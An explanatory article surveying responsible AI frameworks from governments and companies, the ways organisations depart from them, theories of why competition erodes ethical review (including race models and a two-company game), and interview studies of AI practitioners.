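# Responsible AI principles and how organisations depart from them in practice

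## What responsible AI frameworks ask of organisations

Responsible AI is the usual name for the aims and working practices by which organisations try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems fair, safe, transparent, private and accountable. The closely related term human-centred AI means AI designed to serve human needs and rights and kept under human oversight. Governments, companies, professional societies and charities have published hundreds of documents on these subjects, most of them since 2016. They consist mostly of principles, which are general statements of value, such as fairness, that do not specify what anyone has to do. Commitments, which are public promises specific enough for an outsider to check, are rarer.

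The best-known frameworks list broadly similar values but differ more in who issued them, whom they address and what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

### Frameworks from governments and international bodies

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard that governments adopted jointly. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. The Recommendation's five principles apply to "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in a system's life from design to retirement, including businesses that only operate systems built by others. The first principle is that AI should benefit people and the planet. AI actors should also respect the rule of law and human rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. They should tell people when they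 are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the result. Systems should stay safe and secure under normal use and foreseeable misuse. Finally, AI actors should be accountable for following these principles, which includes keeping traceable records of data and decisions and managing risk at every stage.

The OECD principles are fairly concrete for a framework of this kind, but their qualifiers make them less so. Organisations need to explain how a system reached its result only "where feasible and useful", and several other duties apply in a manner "appropriate to the context". To show that a company had fallen short, an outsider would first have to establish what was appropriate in its context. There is also no penalty for falling short, because an OECD recommendation has no legal force. It is a political commitment that adhering governments are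 expected to do their best to meet. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed the principles. The G20 group of large economies based its own AI principles on the same text in June 2019.

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system to clearly cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In May 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also added provisions on misinformation, environmental sustainability and responsible conduct towards suppliers. When read with the clause on labour rights, the supplier provision covers data workers, who are often employed through contractors to label, rate or moderate the material that developers use to train and check AI systems.

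The preamble states the aim of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so that companies would gain customers by being responsible. This is a hopeful view of commercial pressure, meaning the influence of launch dates, rivals, user growth, contracts and investors on a decision. A less hopeful view is that the same pressure makes companies cut corners.

The European Union's contribution came from a committee. The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, and asked it for ethics guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations. According to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, a notice from a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder was a member, the group had 52 experts from technology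 companies, non-governmental organisations and universities. Their guidelines of April 2019 set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- people keep their agency and can oversee the system
- the system is safe and technically sound
- it protects privacy, and its makers handle data properly
- it is transparent
- it treats people fairly, whoever they are, and does not discriminate
- it is good for society and the environment
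- someone answers for the system and its results

The guidelines stood out at the time for their last chapter. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the experts ended with an assessment list for putting the requirements into practice, addressed mainly to people who develop and deploy AI systems. The Commission planned to pilot the list with users in summer 2019. Completing such a list leaves a written record, though it doesn't ensure that the answers are good.

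The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest membership behind it, as all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. It contains four values, ten principles and a long set of policy recommendations to governments on areas including data, health, gender and the environment. It is blunter than the OECD text in places. The member states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. They also called for ethical impact assessments. Like the OECD text, the Recommendation is not legally binding.

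The United States took a more managerial approach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its list of the qualities of a trustworthy system is similar to the OECD's, but most of the framework describes a working method with four functions. "Govern" covers policies and who is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect. "Measure" means testing for the risks this turns up, and "manage" means acting on the results, which can include deciding not to go ahead. The framework is voluntary. An organisation that follows it produces inventories, test results and records of who made each decision, all of which an investigator would later ask to see.

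### Company principles

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees had protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The original list set seven objectives for AI, including that it be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, and be built and tested for safety. It also named four applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. An objective such as "be socially beneficial" is a principle in the strict sense, but the pledge not to build weapons comes close to a commitment, because a contract or a product could show that Google had broken it. Google rewrote the list in February 2025.

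Microsoft has six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These are as general as other companies' principles, but in 2022 Microsoft also published its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that sets out what product teams must do about each one. Under fairness, teams whose systems allocate opportunities in areas such as employment have to look for disparities between demographic groups and reduce them. Few companies have made such internal rules public.

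### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 King Charles III hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the publication of ten more principles. They are named after the Scottish estate where he had met AI leaders in September. After that meeting, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, developed the wording in confidential talks.

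Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the following headings, paraphrased here. AI is an engine of human progress, and prudence at the frontier is common sense. AI must serve people and the environment. Power over it carries responsibility, and humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. All of this holds in the physical world as well as the digital one. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. It can and should expand fulfilling work and widen access to education.

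*King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human, and that companies should protect the entry-level jobs in which young people start out. Thesis9, citing Politico, adds a right to appeal to a human over the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice and education, and special protection from manipulation for children and vulnerable adults. One of the rules' headings also demands that AI be "honest", which on a natural reading rules out sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

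The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes a framework to foster "a human-centred approach to the development and application of AI", with humanity as the author of its own story. The phrase "human-centred" combines two demands that can conflict: that AI should work for people's benefit and that people should keep control of it. For example, a fully automatic diagnostic tool might serve patients better than a doctor does but leave no human involved in the decision.

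Accounts differ on whether anyone signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation mentions only contributors, including people from those companies and Amazon, and Faisal reports that the five-page text lists no signatories. Because the foundation ran the talks and published the result, "contributors" is the safer word. The distinction matters because a company that only helped with the drafting can later deny having promised anything. The foundation also states that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9 notes that no body checks whether companies comply.

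### Which values recur, and how often

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics guidelines and grouped their ethical content under eleven values. Companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18.

| Value | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | absence of bias, equality, accessibility, redress |
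| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
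| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

Five values appear in more than half of the documents, but no value appears in all of them. The sample leans towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom account for 34 documents, while no African or South American country is represented on its own. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* points out that part of this imbalance may come from the search, which covered only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek.

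*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão, Santos and colleagues, 2023), a larger and newer review, sorted 200 documents under 17 principles. Transparency again came first, appearing in roughly four out of five documents, followed by reliability and safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. The same few principles lead both lists, but the difference in percentages doesn't show a trend because the teams grouped the values differently.

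The shared words represent less agreement than the table suggests. Both counts record only whether a value is present, so a passing mention of privacy counts as much as a chapter on it. The recommendations made under "transparency" also varied. Jobin and colleagues found requests to disclose source code, the use of data, the limits of a system, the investments behind it, or simply the fact that AI was in use. These differences partly followed the interests of the issuers. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

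Frameworks also call for outside checks less often than for measures that don't involve an outside checker. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compares guidelines item by item and lists eight that mention public awareness and education about AI, but only four that mention certification of AI products.

### From principle to law: a hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to decide whom to interview. Both say they believe in fairness. That belief can become an enforceable duty in four stages: principle, internal standard, commitment and law.

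At the level of principle, the software company states on its website, "Our AI treats everyone fairly." This doesn't require any named person to do anything, and the only record is the web page. It also doesn't define fairness. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews the top 200, of whom 150 are men and 50 are women. Men then have a 25% chance of an interview and women 12.5%, so the tool is unfair by the test of equal selection rates. But suppose also that 300 of the men and 100 of the women were qualified, and that everyone interviewed was qualified. Qualified men and qualified women then each had a 50% chance, so the tool is fair by the test of equal treatment for equal qualifications, though the measure of "qualified" may itself reflect old prejudices. Both tests have serious defenders, and the principle is compatible with either.

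A company writing an internal standard has to choose a measure of fairness. It might choose selection rates, and require the product team to calculate them for each sex and ethnic group before every release. If any group's rate falls below 80% of the highest group's, a named reviewer must stop the release until the team has fixed or justified the gap. US federal agencies adopted the 80% figure in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. In the example, the ratio is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5, so the reviewer has to stop the release. The proof that the company follows its standard would be a dated test report, the reviewer's written decision and, best of all, a release delayed by that decision, though outsiders can rarely see any of these.

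A commitment is a public promise that outsiders can check, such as "Every January an independent auditor will publish the selection rates for each version of the tool now on sale." The company must hire the auditor and hand over the data, and the auditor must publish the report. By February anyone can see whether the report exists. A company that breaks such a promise damages its reputation and may also break the law, since consumer-protection law in many countries forbids companies to mislead their customers.

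Real commitments vary in how well they pass this test. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and major AI developers concluded in September 2026, sets specific deadlines. LaCasse reports that the developers are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. An observer can check whether these are in place, although nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 were an earlier attempt at the same thing.

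Laws make some responsible AI practices mandatory. New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. It must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city can fine an employer that lacks the audit, the summary or the notice. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies hiring tools as high-risk and divides the duties between developers and employers. Developers must document their tools and manage the risks, while employers must ensure human oversight when they use them.

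A higher rung is more enforceable, but it isn't always more demanding. New York's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, though that may still violate ordinary discrimination law. The hypothetical internal standard would have kept that tool from going on sale.

### How a frontier safety framework differs

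A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publicly sets out how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

A typical framework consists of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it would become unacceptable without further protection. It says how and when it will test for that level. If a model reaches it, the developer promises tighter security around the model, stronger safeguards against misuse, or a halt to release or even to training. Much of the testing is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The results usually appear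 in a model card, a document that the developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, limits and safety tests.

A safety framework at least describes an event, a test result above a set threshold, after which the developer must either do something burdensome or go back on its word. By contrast, every developer can agree with the statement from the Dumfries House list that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", whatever its models can do. In the terms of the hiring example, a safety framework is both an internal standard and a commitment.

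Safety frameworks deal with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and do little or nothing for rejected job applicants or data workers. The developer also sets the threshold, runs or commissions the test, and interprets the result, so much depends on how precisely it defined the threshold beforehand.

### Four kinds of departure

A departure is any gap between what an organisation said it would do and what it did. Invented examples involving the company with the hiring tool can illustrate each of the four kinds.

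Non-implementation means that an organisation publishes a principle but never puts it into practice. For example, a company might publish a commitment to fairness but never give any team a fairness test to run.

Breach means breaking a commitment while it is still in force: the company has promised an audit every January, and January passes without one.

Revision means weakening or withdrawing a commitment, often before it would have constrained the organisation. For example, a company that has committed to doing something "every January" might change the wording to "when appropriate" in December.

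Paper compliance means that an organisation produces the required document or carries out the required review, but makes the same decisions it would have made without it. For example, a reviewer fills in the bias form after the launch date is fixed, and the organisation has never delayed a launch because of a form.

Each kind of departure requires different evidence. A dated promise and a missing report are enough to establish a breach. Comparing two versions of a page reveals a revision, if someone kept the old one. Non-implementation and paper compliance are much harder to see from outside because the organisation looks the same to the public either way, so the evidence tends to come from employees, court files and leaks. Sociologists call the underlying separation of an organisation's formal rules from its daily work "decoupling".

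Ethics washing means using ethical language or structures to look responsible without changing conduct. It is a stronger charge than failing to follow a principle because it concerns the company's intent. Jobin and colleagues noted in 2019 that critics already suspected companies of publishing soft principles to escape regulation. A gap between a company's principles and its conduct doesn't prove such intent, since the company may have meant the principles sincerely and then failed to fund the work.

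Revisions need the most care to judge, because an organisation can change a commitment without departing from it. Some revisions strengthen the text, as when the OECD added the ability to shut down a harmful system. Others replace a rule that didn't work. If the hiring-tool company learned that its audit missed discrimination against older applicants, it would be right to replace that audit with a better one. It is fair to judge conduct against the version in force at the time. If a company announces in December that it will stop its audits and then publishes none in January, it has not broken a commitment that was still in force.

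Revising a rule may harm applicants as much as breaching it, because they lose the same protection, yet the company avoids being accused of a breach. So the timing of a revision matters, as do the company's reasons and what replaces the old rule. For example, dropping an audit that has just returned good results looks very different from dropping one a month before bad results are due.

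## Why theory expects principles to give way under competition

Scholars have proposed several explanations for why organisations depart from their principles, and they disagree about whether anyone intends the departure and whether it happens only under competition. The answers affect which remedies are likely to work. Publicity, for instance, may embarrass a company that only pretends to follow its principles, but it has less effect on one whose staff sincerely believe they follow them.

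### Decoupling and ethics washing

The oldest explanation comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures largely to gain legitimacy, and that these barely affect the daily work. For example, a company sets up a safety office because customers, courts and governments expect a proper company to have one. The office attracts resources and protects the company against charges of negligence, whether or not it makes anything safer.

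General rules often suit particular jobs badly, and following them takes time. An organisation that checked closely whether its work matched its rules would mostly document its own inconsistencies. Managers therefore allow a gap between rules and work, which is known as decoupling. They keep the goals vague, leave staff to solve practical problems informally, and make inspection ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

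Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling above all where outsiders can't easily judge the product. An education, for example, is much harder for a customer to inspect than a car. Responsible AI seems to fit this description well, since few buyers can tell whether a model is fair. Decoupling doesn't require competition, as many of the examples are public bodies, and it doesn't require dishonesty either. Staff assume that their colleagues are competent and acting in good faith, and they work hard behind the scenes to make things work. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent".

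Ethics washing does involve intent. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes technology companies using the language of ethics to support deregulation and self-regulation. Bietti also warns against the opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss moral philosophy itself as public relations. The warning applies to evidence too, because critics who assume that every ethics board is a façade have no reason to check whether any has ever stopped a product.

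### Ethical fading

A third possibility is that people deceive themselves. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that a person can act selfishly while believing that they have kept to their principles, because the ethical side of the decision has faded from view. They name four things that help it fade. The examples here are invented:

- Euphemism: a team calls an untested release "learning from users".
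- The slippery slope: the team skips a test for a small update, then for a larger one, and each step looks like the last.
- Mistakes about causes: the team blames a bad result on the customer who misused the product, and overlooks its own decision to release it.
- A limited view of oneself: team members see the launch from their own position and think of themselves as ethical people, so they don't look for a problem.

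*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) describes when this happens. Before a negotiation, people predict that they will behave as they should. During it they do what seems practical, and afterwards they remember themselves as more principled than they were. If the same is true in companies, executives expect to follow their principles when they write them, but do what seems practical when they approve launches.

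The experiments that Rees and colleagues review fit this account, but some can be explained without it. In one, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented information more often than those who could win $1, which plain calculation would explain equally well. In another, negotiators facing a loss lied more than those facing a gain, but only when they were short of time. This is harder to explain by calculation, because a deadline doesn't make a lie more profitable, but it leaves less time to notice that one is lying. If fading is common, ethics training of the usual kind should do little good, as Tenbrunsel and Messick conclude, because it teaches people to reason about ethical problems that they won't notice when they face them.

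### What medicine has and AI development lacks

AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, which have influenced doctors. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that the medical principles worked because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

Medicine has a shared aim backed by a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. Doctors owe this duty to their patients, whereas AI companies owe it to their shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history. It revised its standards after disasters, including the Nazi experiments that led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and so has a detailed picture of what a good doctor does. It has proven methods for applying principles to clinical decisions, such as ethics committees and a body of earlier cases. Finally, it has legal and professional accountability,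 so a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise.

Hospitals also face commercial pressure, and private companies develop many new drugs, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops profit from overriding the patient's welfare. The argument therefore relies heavily on law, and the law has changed since 2019. The EU's AI Act and New York's hiring rules supply some of the missing accountability, but they do not give developers a general duty to put users first. Mittelstadt does not accuse developers of bad faith. Even a sincere developer would lack guidance on what fairness requires, and could face serious personal consequences for putting the public before the company.

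### Ethics suppression

The newest of these theories gives competition the central role. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the term for a situation in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. It has five mechanisms:

- Reduced escalation capacity: ethics staff can advise but can't stop or change a launch.
- Temporal compression: shorter development cycles leave too little time for a real review.
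- Strategic prioritisation: speed and market position push ethical concerns down the list.
- Organisational fragmentation: legal, policy, engineering and product teams each hold part of the responsibility, so nobody clearly holds it all.
- Visibility without authority: the company displays its ethics work in public but gives the people doing it little power.

Frimpong distinguishes this from ethics washing because reviewers can lose influence even when executives sincerely believe in their principles. The idea is close to decoupling. Its main addition is that reviewers' influence rises and falls with competitive pressure, leadership and public scrutiny.

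The evidence for that addition is thin. Frimpong worked from public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, coded them alone, and had no interviews or internal records. Frimpong also chose companies that were under strong competitive pressure and had known controversies. Without a company under less pressure for comparison, the study can't isolate the effect of that pressure. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated its exposure to pressure as a sign of risk. The five mechanisms are useful as hypotheses to check against what practitioners report.

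### A game between two companies

A simple game shows how competition could defeat good intentions without any self-deception or pretence. Suppose two companies are about to launch rival AI products, and each must decide whether to carry out a safety review first. A review costs 5. Skipping it brings expected harm costs of 15 to the company, from lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. If both companies act alike, each earns 50 before these costs. If only one skips, it launches sooner and earns 70, while the other earns 30. Subtracting the costs gives these payoffs:

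| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 25, B gets 55 |
| **A skips** | A gets 55, B gets 25 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

If B reviews, A gets 55 by skipping and 45 by reviewing. If B skips, A gets 35 by skipping and 25 by reviewing. A therefore gets 10 more by skipping whatever B does, and the same holds for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both skip and get 35 each, although each would have got 45 if both had reviewed.

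A company without a rival would earn 50 either way, so it would do the review, because the review costs 5 and skipping it causes 15 in harm. Competition reverses the decision, because the speed gained by skipping the review now brings in 20 in sales. Adding the 5 saved on the review and subtracting the 15 in harm leaves the advantage of 10.

That advantage disappears if the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, exceeds 10. With a fine of 50 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 5, so skipping still yields more than reviewing. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected penalty is 15. Skipping then yields 40 and reviewing yields 45 when the rival reviews, while skipping yields 20 and reviewing yields 25 when it doesn't. Both companies therefore review, neither pays a fine, and both are better off than they were without the law. A company might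 therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest.

Companies can also have reason to keep reviewing if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each reviews in every round until the other skips, then skips for ever. A company that skips first gains 10 once and loses 10 in every later round. If it values each round's profit at a fraction *d* of the round before, the later losses are worth 10*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 10 when *d* is one half or more. So patient companies can both keep reviewing, provided that each can see whether the other reviewed.

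The result depends on the invented figure of 20 for the sales gained by being first. If that figure were below 10, reviewing would pay even without a fine. The value of being first is uncertain in the AI industry, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity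 between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by the size of the cut divided by *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or teams choose full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with *μ*, because a larger *μ* makes skill count for more than cutting safety.

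The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. The figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes things worse, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

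Knowing teams' capabilities also tends to raise the risk. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to full safety, so a leader that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

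Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different view of information because their firms can react to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so it can't use what it knows to enforce a bargain with a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-maximising firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, even without government intervention, and the firms can limit their pace. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can persist, so two firms may keep racing only because each expects the other to. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before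 its rival notices and responds.

Fudenberg and Koh's result gives little reassurance about ordinary harms, because a biased hiring tool, for example, may injure thousands of applicants without threatening its maker's survival, let alone its competitor's. Rivalry is also not the only reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into the discounting of future losses, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest itself, which is the only one of the three that is competition in the strict sense.

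Laboratory evidence gives these models some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which two players act as competing companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules, under which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices, much as the weaker teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model when each team knows only its own capability. But the researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis that they had not registered in advance. Every version of the game also included a rival, so the experiment does not show how much more carefully people would have behaved without one.

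### The business case for responsibility

The opposing argument is that irresponsibility is bad for business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the standard version in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI. Customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them. Accidents damage a company's reputation, victims can sue, and regulators may respond with burdensome rules. In the two-company game, these consequences raise the harm cost of skipping a review. If that cost rose from 15 to more than 25, reviewing would be more profitable than skipping, even without a fine. Frimpong similarly argues that a company that weakens its oversight may launch sooner but later pay for litigation, redesigns and withdrawn products.

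Drug companies compete strongly and also gain by being early, yet they rarely compete by cutting safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval before sale, doctors and patients who prefer proven drugs, and insurance systems that reward safety. These forces are weaker in AI. Buyers struggle to judge how safe a model is, and the person harmed is often not the buyer. When an employer uses a hiring tool, for example, a rejected applicant may never learn why and cannot put pressure on the vendor by refusing to buy it. Mittelstadt points out that concern for reputation restrains a company only while the public is paying attention.

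Askell and colleagues accept that existing incentives may be too weak, but don't conclude that a race to the bottom is inevitable. They identify five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely: companies trust each other to cooperate, gain a lot if all do, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot if everyone cheats.

In the original game, trusting a rival to review does not change a company's best choice, because skipping yields 10 more even if the rival is certain to review. Now suppose that customers punish a company that is alone in skipping, reducing its payoff from 55 to 40. Reviewing becomes the better reply to a rival that reviews (45 against 40), but skipping is still the better reply to one that skips (35 against 25). A company should then review if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Under these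 payoffs, evidence that a competitor keeps its promises can change what a company does.

Industries have tried to create such conditions themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which observers generally regard as a success, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which has a poorer reputation. A possible reason is that a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties.

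They also warn against treating pure profit-seeking as a literal description of companies. People in companies care about what their products do, so a model of pure profit-seeking is close to a worst case. Treating companies as if they cared only about money may even help make them that way.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

All of these theories can explain why an organisation publishes a principle and has a product that doesn't follow it, but they predict different additional evidence.

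| Explanation | Do the people responsible know? | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Not necessarily; they assume good faith | Gaps in organisations with no rivals, and wider gaps where results are hard to measure |
| Ethics washing | Yes | Internal messages that time ethics announcements to head off a law or a scandal |
| Ethical fading | No | Records of a decision that never mention ethics, by people who raise it before and afterwards |
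| Missing professional supports | Not necessarily | Better conduct where developers have a licence to lose or a legal duty to users |
| Ethics suppression | Not necessarily | Reviewers who could delay launches in quiet periods but not when a rival was about to release |
| Two-company game | Yes, though they need not deceive anyone | Explicit comparisons of the cost of delay with the cost of harm |

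Weak penalties are the sharpest test between calculation and fading. In the game, an expected penalty of 5 doesn't affect what players choose, but one above 10 does. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, found in two studies that a weak penalty produced less cooperation than no penalty. The second study suggested that this happened because the penalty led people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one. If that carries over to companies, a small fine for skipping a review could make reviews rarer.

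The game-theoretic explanation and decoupling imply different behaviour once a company gains a secure lead over its rivals. If competition caused the company to neglect its reviews, it should now restore them, but if its rules were always ceremonial, it has no reason to change.

The business case can also be tested. If it holds, companies that skip reviews should lose more through lawsuits, departing customers and withdrawn products than they gained by launching early, and their competitors should be able to see that they did. If the losses fall mainly on people who are neither customers nor able to sue, companies can keep profiting from skipping reviews.

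## What people inside AI companies report

Since 2019 researchers have interviewed and surveyed thousands of AI practitioners, meaning the developers, designers, managers and others who build AI products. Their accounts mostly agree that companies organise responsible AI work much better than they did in 2019, but that this work still tends to lose when it competes with product development for people, time or money.

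### A review of 161 studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) brought these accounts together in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases by keyword and other databases more selectively, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 that gathered evidence from people working in industry. They left out papers that only presented a tool and studies that covered only government developers, academics, crowdworkers or users.

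The result was 161 studies, two of them from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Some used more than one method.

| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Watching and questioning people as they work | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Few studies in the collection are experiments, so they provide limited evidence about causes. A developer who blames a missing fairness test on a deadline may well be right, but nobody has checked whether the team would have run the test with more time.

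### What has improved

In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Testing for bias usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. Some developers found biases by chance, and others first raised the subject in what they called "water cooler conversations".

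Studies published since 2023 describe responsible AI work as more like an ordinary job than earlier studies did. Companies employ responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some teams have a fixed procedure for fairness testing, and many use software toolkits that few participants in the earlier studies had heard of. Documentation used to depend on people choosing to write things down, but some companies now include it in employees' performance targets. Teams also ask users to help find faults, though usually after settling the main features.

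Some of this improvement may come from a change in who took part. Researchers could recruit many more specialists in responsible AI in 2024 than in 2019, and specialists know more about the subject. Interviewing the same people again avoids this problem. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast interviewed AI developers in 2020 and again in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the second round covered the same 26 practitioners, who thought that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Vaast's abstract gives different figures, with 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Both descriptions could be accurate if 26 people took part twice.

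Vaast was mainly interested in moral ambivalence, where a developer sees reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. More awareness doesn't remove that difficulty. For example, a developer who learns that a model treats two groups differently may also learn that correcting the difference would make the model less accurate for both.

Law seems to explain part of the change. Four surveys in the review asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and privacy came first in all of them. Privacy also has the most established legislation behind it, and European practitioners often said they learned about it through the EU's data protection law. This fits Mittelstadt's argument that principles need legal accountability to have much effect.

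### How responsible AI work loses out

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The figure is rough, since Deng and colleagues also give "more than 120" for the lack of expertise and training. It also counts papers that mention low priority, not companies where someone has measured it. But the complaint appears from the earliest studies to those of 2025, while companies were hiring specialists and adopting formal policies.

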